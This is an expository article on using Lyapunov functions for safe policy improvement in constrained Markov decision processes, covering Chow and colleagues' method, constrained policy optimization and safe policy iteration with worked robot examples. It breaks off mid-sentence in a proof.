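# Lyapunov functions for safe policy improvement in constrained Markov decision processes

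## The constrained problem and the need for safe updates

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions, trying to keep one cost low while holding a second within a fixed limit. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, use CMDPs to specify safety requirements separately from the task. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to improve such an agent step by step, starting from behaviour that respects the limit and staying within it at every step. The method uses Lyapunov functions, a tool from control theory.

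### Two costs and a budget

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions and transition probabilities $P(x'|x,a)$, the chance that the agent lands in state $x'$ after taking action $a$ in state $x$. Each step incurs a task cost $c(x,a)$, the negative of the reward. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a|x)$ to every action in every state. The agent starts at $x_0$, and the episode ends when it reaches a terminal state, after a random number of steps $N$.

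A CMDP adds a safety cost $d(x) \ge 0$, which depends on the state alone, and a budget $d_0$. The two expected totals are

$$C_\pi(x_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c(x_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad D_\pi(x_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} d(x_t)\Big],$$

and the problem is to find the policy with the smallest $C_\pi(x_0)$ among those with $D_\pi(x_0) \le d_0$. A policy that meets this limit is feasible. If any feasible policy exists, some optimal policy looks only at the current state and ignores the history, so the search can stop at policies of that kind.

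Suppose a robot has to cross a cluttered room, a problem that Chow and colleagues use in a grid version to test their algorithms. Each move adds 1 to the task cost, each step on an obstacle adds 1 to the safety cost, and the expected safety cost per trip must not exceed 5. The robot can take a short route with eight steps on obstacles or a long route with two. Always taking the short route would exceed the limit. Choosing between the routes with a fair coin gives an expected safety cost of exactly 5, and a lower expected task cost than always taking the long route. The best policy in a CMDP may therefore have to randomise, which is never necessary in a finite MDP without constraints.

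The 2018 paper assumes, as we do here, that episodes end within a fixed number of steps. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) instead lets the process run forever and multiplies a cost $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. These weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which takes the place of the episode length, so a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. Discounting also slightly changes the meaning of the budget, because at this discount factor a touch at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a touch.

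Most of what follows rests on one piece of machinery, the Bellman operator. For a policy $\pi$ and any cost $h$, it turns a function $V$ of the state into another one:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi,h}[V](x)=\sum_a \pi(a|x)\Big[h(x,a)+\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,V(x')\Big].$$

(With discounting, a factor $\gamma$ goes in front of the inner sum.) We can treat $V$ as a guess at the total cost still to come from each state. The operator returns a revised guess, which is the cost of the present step plus the old guess at the state where the agent lands. The safety value function $D_\pi$, which gives the expected total safety cost from every state and not just the initial one, is the only function the operator leaves unchanged: $D_\pi=\mathcal{T}_{\pi,d}[D_\pi]$. It is therefore the operator's unique fixed point, and applying the operator repeatedly converges to it from any initial guess.

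For example, suppose the robot starts at a doorway and is equally likely to step onto an obstacle or straight to its goal. Once on the obstacle, it stays there for another step with probability 0.2 and otherwise reaches the goal. The value at the obstacle solves $D=1+0.2D$, which gives 1.25, and the value at the doorway is half of that, 0.625. Starting from zero everywhere and applying the operator repeatedly gives 1, then 1.2, then 1.24 at the obstacle, converging to 1.25.

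### What "safe" means here

In this literature, a "safe" policy is only a feasible one, meaning that its average safety cost over trips stays within the budget. The coin-flipping robot is therefore safe on a budget of five, although half its trips touch eight obstacles. Since the safety cost is never negative, Markov's inequality gives a weak guarantee about single trips. The chance of $k$ or more touches is at most $5/k$, so no more than one trip in ten can involve fifty or more.

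Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, distinguish this notion of safety from two stricter ones. Pointwise safety requires the system to satisfy its constraints at every time step, while a chance constraint requires the whole trajectory to stay inside a safe set with probability at least $1-\delta$. They note that many CMDP algorithms control the expected cost without guaranteeing that an individual trajectory stays in the safe set. A robot whose policy is "safe" in this sense can still roll into a stairwell. The exception is a budget of zero, because a non-negative total cost can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. But such a budget requires a starting policy with no safety cost and leaves no slack for improvement.

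A CMDP can express a limit on the probability of ever reaching a hazard if the state includes one extra bit of memory. Chow and colleagues extend the state from $x$ to a pair $(x,s)$, where $s$ starts at 1 and drops to 0 permanently once the agent has been in a hazardous state. The safety cost is 1 when the agent is in a hazardous state with $s=1$, and 0 otherwise. Because only the first visit counts, the total cost over an episode is 1 if the agent ever reaches a hazard and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total is the probability of reaching a hazard. A budget of 0.01 therefore limits that probability to one per cent.

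The bit has to drop on the step after the hazardous state, as in the paper's formula for the transition probabilities. The paper's appendix also contains a version in which the bit drops on arrival, but that rule would never count a hazard reached after the start. Even with the correct timing, the agent incurs no further safety cost after the first visit, so nothing in the problem discourages a second visit, which a designer may not want. Limiting the expected number of visits avoids this. It is also the stricter requirement for the same $d_0$, because the probability of at least one visit never exceeds the expected number of visits.

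### The exact solution of a small, known problem

When the states and actions are few and the transition probabilities are known, a single linear program solves the CMDP. Its variables are the occupancy measure $\rho(x,a)$, the expected number of times per episode that the agent is in state $x$ and takes action $a$, rather than the action probabilities. The expected total task cost, $\sum \rho(x,a)c(x,a)$, and the expected total safety cost, $\sum \rho(x,a)d(x)$, are both linear in $\rho$.

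Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The visits to each state have to match the arrivals there,

$$\sum_a \rho(x,a)=\mathbf{1}\{x=x_0\}+\sum_{x',a'}P(x|x',a')\,\rho(x',a'),$$

where the first term on the right is 1 at the start state and 0 elsewhere. The program minimises the task cost subject to these balance equations, to $\rho \ge 0$ and to the budget. The optimal policy then follows by division, $\pi(a|x)=\rho(x,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(x,a')$. In the two-route example the solution puts half a visit on each action at the fork, which is the coin flip.

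The program is hard to solve for large problems because, according to Chow and colleagues, the computation grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. Their 25 by 25 grid with four moves has about 2,500 pairs, which is manageable, but doubling the number of states multiplies the computation by eight, and a robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states. The program also requires $P$, which a learning agent usually does not have.

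### Policies along the way

An agent that does not know $P$ has to collect experience by running its current policy. A physical robot therefore carries out every intermediate policy in the real world, so a method that eventually produces a feasible policy can still cause a lot of damage during training.

The learner approximates the value function with a critic, usually a neural network that takes in a state, or a state and an action, and estimates the future cost. Training adjusts the critic to better satisfy the Bellman equation on the transitions the agent has sampled. A constrained agent typically has one critic for the task cost and another for the safety cost. If the safety critic underestimates the safety cost, an unsafe policy can look feasible.

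The most common approach to CMDPs, the Lagrangian method, folds the limit into the objective. It looks for

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; C_\pi(x_0)+\lambda\,(D_\pi(x_0)-d_0).$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the Lagrangian problem is an ordinary MDP with cost $c+\lambda d$, which any standard algorithm can handle. During training, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the policy exceeds the constraint limit and lowers it when the policy stays below the limit. The right multiplier leads to the optimal policy, but until $\lambda$ reaches that value, the penalty may be too weak, and the algorithm raises it only after the policy has exceeded the limit.

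Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) observed this in simulation in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. They rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe zone. The Lagrangian agent kept roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its safety cost shot up faster than the multiplier could adjust. In the simpler tasks, a very high initial multiplier of 1,000 did keep the agent within the limit, but its task performance could suffer badly.

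The method that Achiam and colleagues propose, constrained policy optimization (CPO), controls each update directly. It picks the new policy that looks best on the task, subject to two conditions: the estimated safety cost of the new policy is within budget, and the new policy stays within a small average distance $\delta$ of the old one, in a region of policies called the trust region. (The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) The estimate uses the states that the old policy visits, so it is reliable only nearby. Their theorem bounds what can go wrong:

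$$D_{\text{new}}(x_0)\le d_0+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\, m}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $m$ is the largest change in expected safety cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards.

This bounds the size of a violation, but only loosely. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$ the extra term is about $1{,}400\,m$, so even $m=0.01$ would allow fourteen touches on top of a budget of five. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that guarantees feasibility, but they set it aside because its steps would be too small to be useful. In their simulations, CPO did far better than the worst case and held the safety cost almost exactly at the limit in the simpler tasks. The practical version has to approximate the update from samples, so it includes a recovery step, used after a bad update, whose sole purpose is to reduce the safety cost.

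Chow and colleagues (2018) credited CPO with keeping policies safe during training, which is more than its theorem guarantees. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) states more carefully that CPO bounds the magnitude of the worst-case violation at each update. Chow and colleagues' criticism was that CPO's convergence is hard to analyse and its method is hard to apply to other learning algorithms.

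### Lyapunov functions before 2018

In control theory, a Lyapunov function is used to prove that a system is stable. It assigns a number to each state, zero at the point where the system should settle and positive everywhere else, and this number falls at each step as the system moves. Energy is the standard example. Friction reduces a rolling ball's kinetic energy, so we know the ball must come to rest without computing its path. A Lyapunov function therefore lets us prove that a system will eventually settle by checking only that the number falls from each state to the next.

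Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to learning agents, building on a technical report by Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000), *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. An engineer designs a Lyapunov function $L$ and restricts the agent to actions that decrease it. These actions are often whole pre-built controllers. If each step lowers $L$ by at least $\Delta$ or lands in a target set, the system reaches that set within $\lceil L(x_0)/\Delta \rceil$ steps. It also never visits a state where $L$ is higher than at the start, which can serve as a notion of safety. These guarantees hold for any learner, even one that chooses actions at random. The difficulty is in designing $L$, and Perkins and Barto concede that a suitable function may be hard to find and that the restriction may rule out acceptable behaviour that would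 perform better.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses Lyapunov functions to certify safety when the agent only partly knows the dynamics. It defines safety through the region of attraction, a set of states that the system never leaves after entering and from which it converges to its goal. If a Lyapunov function $v$ decreases at every step within the set where $v(x)\le c$, except at the goal itself, that set is a region of attraction. The agent models the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error bar for each prediction, and counts a state as safe only if $v$ would decrease even at the pessimistic end of the error bar. It then gathers data inside the region, which shrinks the error bars, and adjusts the policy to enlarge the region. In simulation, the agent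 learned to control an inverted pendulum without ever letting it fall.

Both lines of work study whether the state stays in, or returns to, a good region, and neither includes a constraint budget. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) had already applied Lyapunov functions to CMDPs, but it used them to define a class of processes to which its linear programs apply, not to enforce the constraint.

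Chow and colleagues claimed in 2018 to be the first to use Lyapunov functions to model the constraint of a CMDP, and complained that earlier Lyapunov functions were hand-crafted. This criticism applies well to Perkins and Barto, but less well to Berkenkamp and colleagues, who take $v$ as given in their theory and use the task's value function in their experiments. That value function is a Lyapunov function whenever the cost is positive everywhere except at the goal.

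Chow and colleagues added a Lyapunov function computed from the CMDP's safety cost. They start from a feasible baseline policy $\pi_B$ and compute its safety value function $D_{\pi_B}$ with any policy evaluation method. If $D_{\pi_B}(x_0)$ is below $d_0$, they raise the function to use the difference. A new policy is also feasible if, at every state, the immediate safety cost plus the expected value of the resulting function at the next state is no more than the function's value at the current state.

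## How a per-state condition bounds total safety cost

A safety budget for a whole episode is hard to enforce one step at a time, because whether a risky step will break the budget depends on what the agent does later. The simplest remedy is to give every step an equal share, and Chow and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind. If an episode lasts at most $\bar T$ steps, the policy must keep the expected safety cost of the next state at or below $d_0/\bar T$ in every state. The shares then add up to at most $d_0$, so the policy is feasible if the start state has no safety cost. But this rule is very strict. With a budget of five obstacle touches and episodes of up to 200 steps, no move could have more than a 2.5 per cent chance of landing on an obstacle, so a robot could never cross one deliberately, even though its budget would cover five. A Lyapunov function replaces the equal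 shares with amounts that differ from state to state.

### The Lyapunov condition

Let $\pi_B$ be a feasible baseline policy. A function $L$ of the state is a Lyapunov function for $\pi_B$, in the sense of Chow and colleagues, if

- $L(x)\ge 0$ at every state,
- $L(x)=0$ at terminal states,
- $L(x_0)\le d_0$ at the start state, and
- $\mathcal{T}_{\pi_B,d}[L](x)\le L(x)$ at every non-terminal state.

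We can think of $L(x)$ as an allowance, the largest total safety cost that the agent may expect to incur from $x$ onwards. Written out, the last requirement is

$$d(x)+\sum_a \pi_B(a|x)\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,L(x')\;\le\; L(x),$$

so the allowance at $x$ has to cover the safety cost of being there plus the average allowance at the next state. (With discounting, a factor $\gamma$ again goes in front of the sum over next states.) The inequality concerns averages only. The agent may well land in a state with a higher allowance than the one it left, as long as the other places where it could have landed make up for it.

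The baseline's safety value function $D_{\pi_B}$ is always one such function. It is non-negative because safety costs are, and it is zero at terminal states because no cost follows. It is at most $d_0$ at the start because the baseline is feasible. It meets the last requirement with equality because it is the fixed point of $\mathcal{T}_{\pi_B,d}$.

Now fix some $L$ from this set and look for other policies. The policies induced by $L$ are those that satisfy the same inequality with $\pi$ in place of $\pi_B$:

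$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi,d}[L](x)\le L(x)\quad\text{at every non-terminal } x.$$

The baseline policy meets the condition. Whether a policy meets it at $x$ depends only on the policy's action probabilities at $x$, so an algorithm can choose those probabilities one state at a time. Because $L$ comes entirely from the baseline, the algorithm also does not need $D_\pi$, the new policy's own safety value function, which it could learn only by running or simulating the new policy.

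### From single steps to the whole trip

Suppose that $\pi$ is an induced policy. At the start state, the condition gives

$$L(x_0)\ge d(x_0)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[L(x_1)].$$

It also holds at $x_1$, whichever state that turns out to be, so $L(x_1)\ge d(x_1)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[L(x_2)\,|\,x_1]$. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives $L(x_0)\ge\mathbb{E}_\pi[d(x_0)+d(x_1)+L(x_2)]$, and continuing in this way up to step $n$ gives

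$$L(x_0)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}d(x_t)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[L(x_n)].$$

Once $n$ reaches the maximum episode length, the agent must be in a terminal state, so the last term is zero and the sum is the full safety cost of the episode. Therefore $D_\pi(x_0)\le L(x_0)\le d_0$, and $\pi$ is feasible. The same argument from any other starting state gives $D_\pi(x)\le L(x)$ at every state.

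Chow and colleagues prove this using the Bellman operator. The operator preserves order, meaning that a larger guess leads to a larger revised guess. So if one application does not raise $L$ anywhere, later applications won't either. Repeated applications converge to $D_\pi$ from any initial guess, so $D_\pi$ cannot lie above $L$. In the obstacle example from the previous section, the robot stays for another step with probability 0.2 and the true value is 1.25. A guess of 2 satisfies the inequality, because $1+0.2\times2=1.4$ is below 2, and further applications give 1.28, then 1.256, falling towards 1.25. A guess of 1 fails, because $1+0.2\times 1=1.2$ is above 1. The inequality holds exactly for guesses of 1.25 or more.

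Chow and colleagues grant that their assumption of a maximum episode length may seem restrictive. A robot that pushes against a wall forever would violate it. They need the assumption to show that the Bellman operator converges, but the safety bound holds without it. Since $L(x_n)$ is never negative, we can drop it from the inequality above, so the expected safety cost of the first $n$ steps is at most $L(x_0)$ for every $n$. The robot therefore stays within its safety budget even if it never finishes its task. Cutting off episodes with a time limit also preserves the bound, because it only removes costs that are zero or positive.

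This argument comes from the Comparison Theorem for Markov chains, random processes whose next state depends only on the present one. *Running in Circles* (2014), a study of packet routing on ring networks, gives the rough idea that if a non-negative function of the state tends to fall, the system's expected return time is finite. Here the function falls on average by at least a constant amount per step, so summing that constant along the trajectory counts the steps. *State-dependent Foster-Lyapunov criteria for subgeometric convergence of Markov chains* (2009) uses the theorem more generally to bound an expected sum along a random path using the function's starting value. Replacing the constant with the safety cost $d(x)$ gives the bound for CMDPs.

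### Making room for a different policy

With $L=D_{\pi_B}$, the condition is safe but very restrictive. The left side is then the predicted safety cost of following $\pi$ for one step and the baseline afterwards, and it may not exceed the baseline's own value at any state. The new policy cannot take a slightly riskier action at one state, even if it makes up for this at another. Its safety cost from every state can only stay the same or fall, so it cannot use any of the remaining budget. Chow and colleagues suggest the policy with the lowest possible safety cost as one possible baseline. Starting from that policy, the agent could only switch between equally safe actions, however large the budget.

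To make room, they add an auxiliary cost $\varepsilon(x)\ge0$ at each state and evaluate the baseline on the sum of the two:

$$L_\varepsilon(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big(d(x_t)+\varepsilon(x_t)\big)\,\Big|\,x\Big].$$

This is an ordinary value function for the cost $d+\varepsilon$, so it solves the Bellman equation $L_\varepsilon(x)=\mathcal{T}_{\pi_B,d}[L_\varepsilon](x)+\varepsilon(x)$. In other words, the baseline meets the Lyapunov condition with exactly $\varepsilon(x)$ to spare at every state. The requirement at the start state becomes

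$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\varepsilon(x_t)\Big]\;\le\; d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0),$$

so the auxiliary cost that the baseline would accumulate over a trip has to fit into the unused budget. Within this limit there are many ways to spread $\varepsilon$ over the states, and safe policy iteration picks one by solving a linear program.

Every Lyapunov function $L$ for $\pi_B$ can be written in this form, so choosing a Lyapunov function is equivalent to choosing an auxiliary cost. Given $L$, we define $\varepsilon(x) = L(x)-\mathcal{T}_{\pi_B,d}[L](x)$, which is non-negative by the last requirement. Then $L$ and $L_\varepsilon$ solve the same Bellman equation and are therefore equal.

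A little algebra turns the condition on $\pi$ into the form that the algorithms use. Let

$$Q_L(x,a)=d(x)+\varepsilon(x)+\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,L(x')$$

be the state-action version of $L$, the value of taking action $a$ once and following the baseline afterwards. Averaging it over the baseline's actions gives back $L(x)=\sum_a\pi_B(a|x)Q_L(x,a)$. Averaging it over the new policy's actions gives $\mathcal{T}_{\pi,d}[L](x)+\varepsilon(x)$. The condition $\mathcal{T}_{\pi,d}[L](x)\le L(x)$ is therefore the same as

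$$\sum_a\big(\pi(a|x)-\pi_B(a|x)\big)\,Q_L(x,a)\;\le\;\varepsilon(x).$$

The constraint is linear in $\pi(a|x)$ because everything else in it comes from the baseline. The original budget constraint is a single inequality, but $D_\pi(x_0)$ involves products of the action probabilities at all the states along a trajectory. The Lyapunov method replaces it with one linear inequality per state, each involving only the action probabilities at that state.

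When the safety cost depends on the state alone, an action affects safety only through the next state. The terms $d(x)$ and $\varepsilon(x)$ inside $Q_L$ are the same for every action, and the differences $\pi(a|x)-\pi_B(a|x)$ sum to zero, so both terms cancel. The left side reduces to the change in the average allowance at the next state.

### A one-state example

Consider a robot that drives round a track forever, so that there is only one state. On each lap it drives either fast, with a safety cost of 1, or slowly, with a safety cost of 0. The discount factor is 0.9, the budget is 5, and the baseline drives fast with probability 0.2. (In both of Chow and colleagues' papers the safety cost depends only on the state. Here it depends on the action, so $d(x,a)$ replaces $d(x)$ in $Q_L$ and no longer cancels, but the rest of the derivation is unchanged.)

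The baseline's expected safety cost is 0.2 per lap, and the discount weights sum to 10, so $D_{\pi_B}=2$, which leaves 3 of the budget of 5 unused. An auxiliary cost of $\varepsilon$ per lap adds $10\varepsilon$ to the total, so the largest that fits is $\varepsilon=0.3$, which raises $L$ to 5.

Then $Q_L$ is $1+0.3+0.9\times5=5.8$ for driving fast and $0.3+0.9\times5=4.8$ for driving slowly. If the new policy drives fast with probability $p$, the linear constraint reads

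$$(p-0.2)\times5.8+(0.2-p)\times4.8\;\le\;0.3,$$

or $p-0.2\le0.3$. The robot may therefore drive fast up to half the time. At $p=0.5$ its total safety cost is $0.5\times10=5$, exactly the budget.

Raising the auxiliary cost $\varepsilon$ lets the robot drive fast more often. With $\varepsilon=0$, $L$ is 2 and the robot may drive fast no more often than before. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $L$ is 3 and the limit on $p$ rises to 0.3, which leaves 2 of the budget unused. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, the constraint would allow $p=0.6$ and a total safety cost of 6, but $L$ would also be 6, which violates the requirement at the start state.

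### Where budget goes unused

The proof shows that an induced policy spends at most $L(x_0)$. We can also work out exactly how much less it spends. For any policy $\pi$, define the gap at a state as the amount by which the Lyapunov condition holds there:

$$g_\pi(x)=L(x)-\mathcal{T}_{\pi,d}[L](x).$$

Along a trajectory of $\pi$, the gap at step $t$ is $L(x_t)-d(x_t)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[L(x_{t+1})\,|\,x_t]$. When we add up the gaps over a trip and take the expectation, each $L(x_{t+1})$ cancels against the $L$ term of the next step. Only the first term, $L(x_0)$, the last one, which is zero at a terminal state, and the safety costs remain. Rearranging gives

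$$D_\pi(x_0)=L(x_0)-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}g_\pi(x_t)\Big].$$

With discounting, each gap has a weight of $\gamma^t$. Chow and colleagues use a similar telescoping sum in their appendix to compare the task costs of two policies.

The gap at a state is also the slack in the linear constraint, $\varepsilon(x)$ minus the left-hand side. If the robot on the track drives fast with probability 0.4, it uses only 0.2 of the 0.3 available per lap. The gap of 0.1 per lap adds up to 1 over the discounted future, so the robot's total safety cost is 4, against a limit of 5.

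Budget can therefore go unused because $L(x_0)$ is below $d_0$ or because the policy leaves a gap at states it visits. Such a gap is sometimes unavoidable. In an empty corridor where every action is equally safe, no action can raise the left-hand side of the constraint above zero, so any auxiliary cost assigned there goes unused each time the robot passes through.

The identity holds for every policy, including those that violate the Lyapunov condition at some states and so have negative gaps there. Such a policy can still be feasible if its positive gaps outweigh the negative ones. The Lyapunov method rejects it anyway, because the balance depends on how often the new policy visits each state, which nobody knows before evaluating the policy.

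### When the new policy visits different states

CPO, the trust-region method from the previous section, averages the predicted changes in safety cost over the states that the old policy visits. This makes the update easy to compute because, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) points out, the new policy then enters the problem only through the distribution of the current action. But the average uses the wrong weights once the new policy visits different states.

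A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the robot comes to a fork and turns left with probability $p$. The left path leads to a second fork, where the robot turns left with probability $q$. It touches an obstacle once if it turns left both times and never otherwise, so its expected safety cost is $pq$. The baseline has $p=q=0.1$, which gives an expected cost of 0.01, and the budget is 0.15.

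Consider a new policy with $p=1$ and $q=0.3$. At the first fork, always turning left raises the predicted cost by 0.09, from 0.01 to 0.1. At the second fork, the change in $q$ raises the predicted cost by 0.2, but this counts as only 0.02 because the baseline reaches that fork on one trip in ten. Adding both changes to the baseline cost of 0.01 gives a prediction of 0.12, which is within budget. The true cost is 0.3, twice the budget, because the robot now reaches the second fork on every trip. CPO uses a trust region to prevent policy changes this large.

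The Lyapunov condition handles the same case without limiting the distance between the policies. Suppose we set the allowance at the second fork to 0.3, with no auxiliary cost at the obstacle. The robot may then turn left at that fork with probability up to 0.3. At the first fork, where the allowance is the whole budget, the condition is $0.3\,p\le0.15$, so $p$ can be at most 0.5. Using both limits gives an expected cost of $0.5\times0.3=0.15$, exactly the budget. A larger allowance at the second fork lowers the limit on $p$. To let the robot turn left every time at the first fork, we have to lower the allowance at the second to 0.15, which also limits $q$ to 0.15.

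The gaps of an induced policy are non-negative at every state, so their weighted sum in the gap identity is non-negative whatever the weights are. The new policy's safety cost therefore cannot exceed $L(x_0)$, even if the policy visits some states ten times as often as the baseline and others never. A constraint on the average gap would not guarantee this, because changing the weights could make a positive average negative.

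This example also shows that the linear constraints exclude some feasible policies. The policies with $p=1$, $q=0.15$ and with $p=0.15$, $q=1$ are both feasible, but the policy halfway between them, with $p=q=0.575$, has an expected cost of 0.33, which exceeds the limit of 0.15. No set of linear constraints on $p$ and $q$ can therefore describe the feasible region exactly. If $\ell$ is the allowance at the second fork, the induced policies are those with $q\le\ell$ and $p\le0.15/\ell$. They form a rectangle inside the feasible region that touches its curved boundary at one corner. Each choice of $\ell$ gives a different rectangle, and none contains all the feasible policies.

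### What the guarantee requires

The method needs a feasible baseline because no valid Lyapunov function exists without one. Setting $\pi=\pi_B$ in the proof shows that any $L$ meeting the last requirement satisfies $L(x_0)\ge D_{\pi_B}(x_0)$, so if the baseline exceeds the budget, $L(x_0)$ does too. Once we have a valid $L$, the proof no longer uses the baseline. The new policy is also feasible, so it can serve as the baseline for the next update.

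The bound also requires exact values of $L$ and $Q_L$. By the gap identity, if the condition fails by up to $\eta$ at each step, the total safety cost can exceed $L(x_0)$ by as much as $\eta$ times the expected number of steps. This problem becomes serious when a neural network estimates the values.

Finally, the inequality must hold at every state that the new policy can reach. Other states do not matter because they do not appear in the sum of gaps. But the new policy may reach states that the baseline never visits. If the baseline always turned right at the first fork, its trips would contain no information about the second fork, which lies to the left. An algorithm that knows the transition probabilities can still compute $L$ there, but one that learns only from the baseline's experience has to estimate $L$ without data from that fork. It needs this value to decide whether turning left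 at the first fork is safe.

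## Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

A feasible baseline policy usually has many valid Lyapunov functions, one for each way of spreading the auxiliary cost $\varepsilon$ over the states. Chow and colleagues give two exact algorithms, safe policy iteration (SPI) and safe value iteration (SVI), that choose one of these functions and use it to improve the policy. Both need a finite problem with known transition probabilities. Both repeatedly choose $\varepsilon$ for the current policy, compute the Lyapunov function $L$ from it, and improve the policy within the limits that $L$ sets.

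### Choosing the auxiliary cost

Ideally, the induced policies would include the optimal one, but choosing $\varepsilon$ to ensure this requires knowing the optimal policy. Chow and colleagues therefore make $\varepsilon$ as large as the budget allows, hoping that a larger auxiliary cost admits more policies. Since $\varepsilon$ has a separate value for each state, they maximize the sum of these values.

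Let $\mu(x)$ be the expected number of times per trip that the baseline visits state $x$. The auxiliary cost then solves the linear program

$$\max_{\varepsilon\ge0}\;\sum_x \varepsilon(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_x\mu(x)\,\varepsilon(x)\;\le\; d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0).$$

The constraint is the requirement from the previous section that the auxiliary cost of a trip fit into the unused budget. To find $\mu$, let $P_B$ be the matrix of the baseline's transition probabilities between non-terminal states. Its $n$-th power contains the probabilities of being in each state $n$ steps later. The powers sum to $(I-P_B)^{-1}$, whose row for $x_0$ contains the expected number of visits to each state.

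One unit of $\varepsilon$ adds 1 to the sum wherever we put it, but it uses up $\mu(x)$ units of budget. The best solution is therefore to put everything on the state $\underline{x}$ that the baseline visits least:

$$\varepsilon(\underline{x})=\frac{d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)}{\mu(\underline{x})},\qquad \varepsilon(x)=0\ \text{ elsewhere.}$$

In the earlier example with two forks, the robot touches an obstacle only if it turns left at both. The baseline policy turns left with probability 0.1 each time, so on average the robot visits the first fork once per trip, the second 0.1 times and the obstacle 0.01 times. Its expected safety cost is 0.01 and the budget is 0.15, which leaves 0.14 unused. The linear program puts an auxiliary cost of $0.14/0.01=14$ on the obstacle, where the robot has no decision to make, and nothing on the forks. $L$ is then 15 at the obstacle, 1.5 at the second fork and 0.15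 at the first, so the robot may still turn left with probability at most 0.1 at either fork.

If the baseline never visits some state, the program has no finite solution, because auxiliary cost at that state uses no budget and the sum can grow without limit. The formula also divides by zero in this case.

Chow and colleagues also give a simpler choice, which assigns the same auxiliary cost to every state. The expected visits add up to the expected length of a trip, so the largest constant that fits is

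$$\varepsilon=\frac{d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}[N]}.$$

With discounting, the weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the constant becomes $(1-\gamma)(d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0))$. For the robot on the track in the previous section, this is a tenth of the unused budget of 3, or 0.3 per lap. When the expected length is hard to compute, Chow and colleagues suggest replacing it with the maximum length $\bar T$. This keeps the policy feasible but can leave much of the budget unused. For example, if three touches are unused and an average trip takes 50 steps, the constant is 0.06 per step, but dividing by a maximum of 200 steps instead lowers it to 0.015.

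### One iteration of SPI

SPI starts from a feasible policy $\pi_0$. At iteration $k$ it performs three steps:

1. Evaluate the safety cost of the current policy $\pi_k$, choose $\varepsilon_k$ and compute the Lyapunov function $L$ by solving the Bellman equation for the cost $d+\varepsilon_k$.
2. Compute the task cost $C_{\pi_k}(x)$ of the current policy from every state.
3. At every state, choose new action probabilities by solving

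$$\min_{\pi(\cdot|x)}\;\sum_a\pi(a|x)\,Q_c(x,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a\big(\pi(a|x)-\pi_k(a|x)\big)Q_L(x,a)\le\varepsilon_k(x),$$

where $Q_c(x,a)=c(x,a)+\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,C_{\pi_k}(x')$ is the task cost of taking action $a$ once and following $\pi_k$ afterwards. The new probabilities at all the states form $\pi_{k+1}$, which is the baseline for the next iteration.

The problem in step 3 is a small linear program whose unknowns are the action probabilities. These must be non-negative, sum to one, and satisfy the Lyapunov inequality. Only the last two constraints involve several actions at once, so some optimal solution uses at most two actions. Ordinary policy iteration picks the single action with the lowest $Q_c$ at each state. SPI does the same where the Lyapunov inequality permits it, and otherwise mixes an action with lower $Q_c$ and a safer one.

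Suppose a trip takes ten minutes if the robot turns right at the first fork, six if it turns left and then right, and four if it turns left twice and crosses the obstacle. The task cost is the time in minutes. Turning left is faster at both forks, so SPI raises the probability of turning left at each as far as it can. We use the constant auxiliary cost, which is $0.14/1.11\approx0.126$. This gives an $L$ of 1.126 at the obstacle, 0.239 at the second fork and 0.15 at the first. The robot may therefore turn left with probability up to $0.239/1.126\approx0.212$ at the second fork and $0.15/0.239\approx0.628$ at the first. This update shortens the expected trip from 9.58 to 7.22 minutes and raises the expected safety cost from 0.01 to 0.133. The next iteration has only 0.017 of unused budget to distribute and shortens the expected trip to 7.02 minutes.

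### Why each policy is feasible and no worse than the last

Any solution of the small linear programs is an induced policy, and induced policies are feasible. If $\pi_k$ is feasible, its unused budget is nonnegative, so $\varepsilon=0$ satisfies the program for the auxiliary cost and the iteration can continue. Every policy that SPI produces from a feasible start is therefore feasible.

The task cost never rises because SPI could always have kept the old policy. Setting $\pi=\pi_k$ makes the left side of the Lyapunov inequality zero, which is at most $\varepsilon_k(x)$. The old action probabilities are thus among the candidates at every state, and their expected $Q_c$ is exactly $C_{\pi_k}(x)$. The new probabilities minimise the same quantity, so

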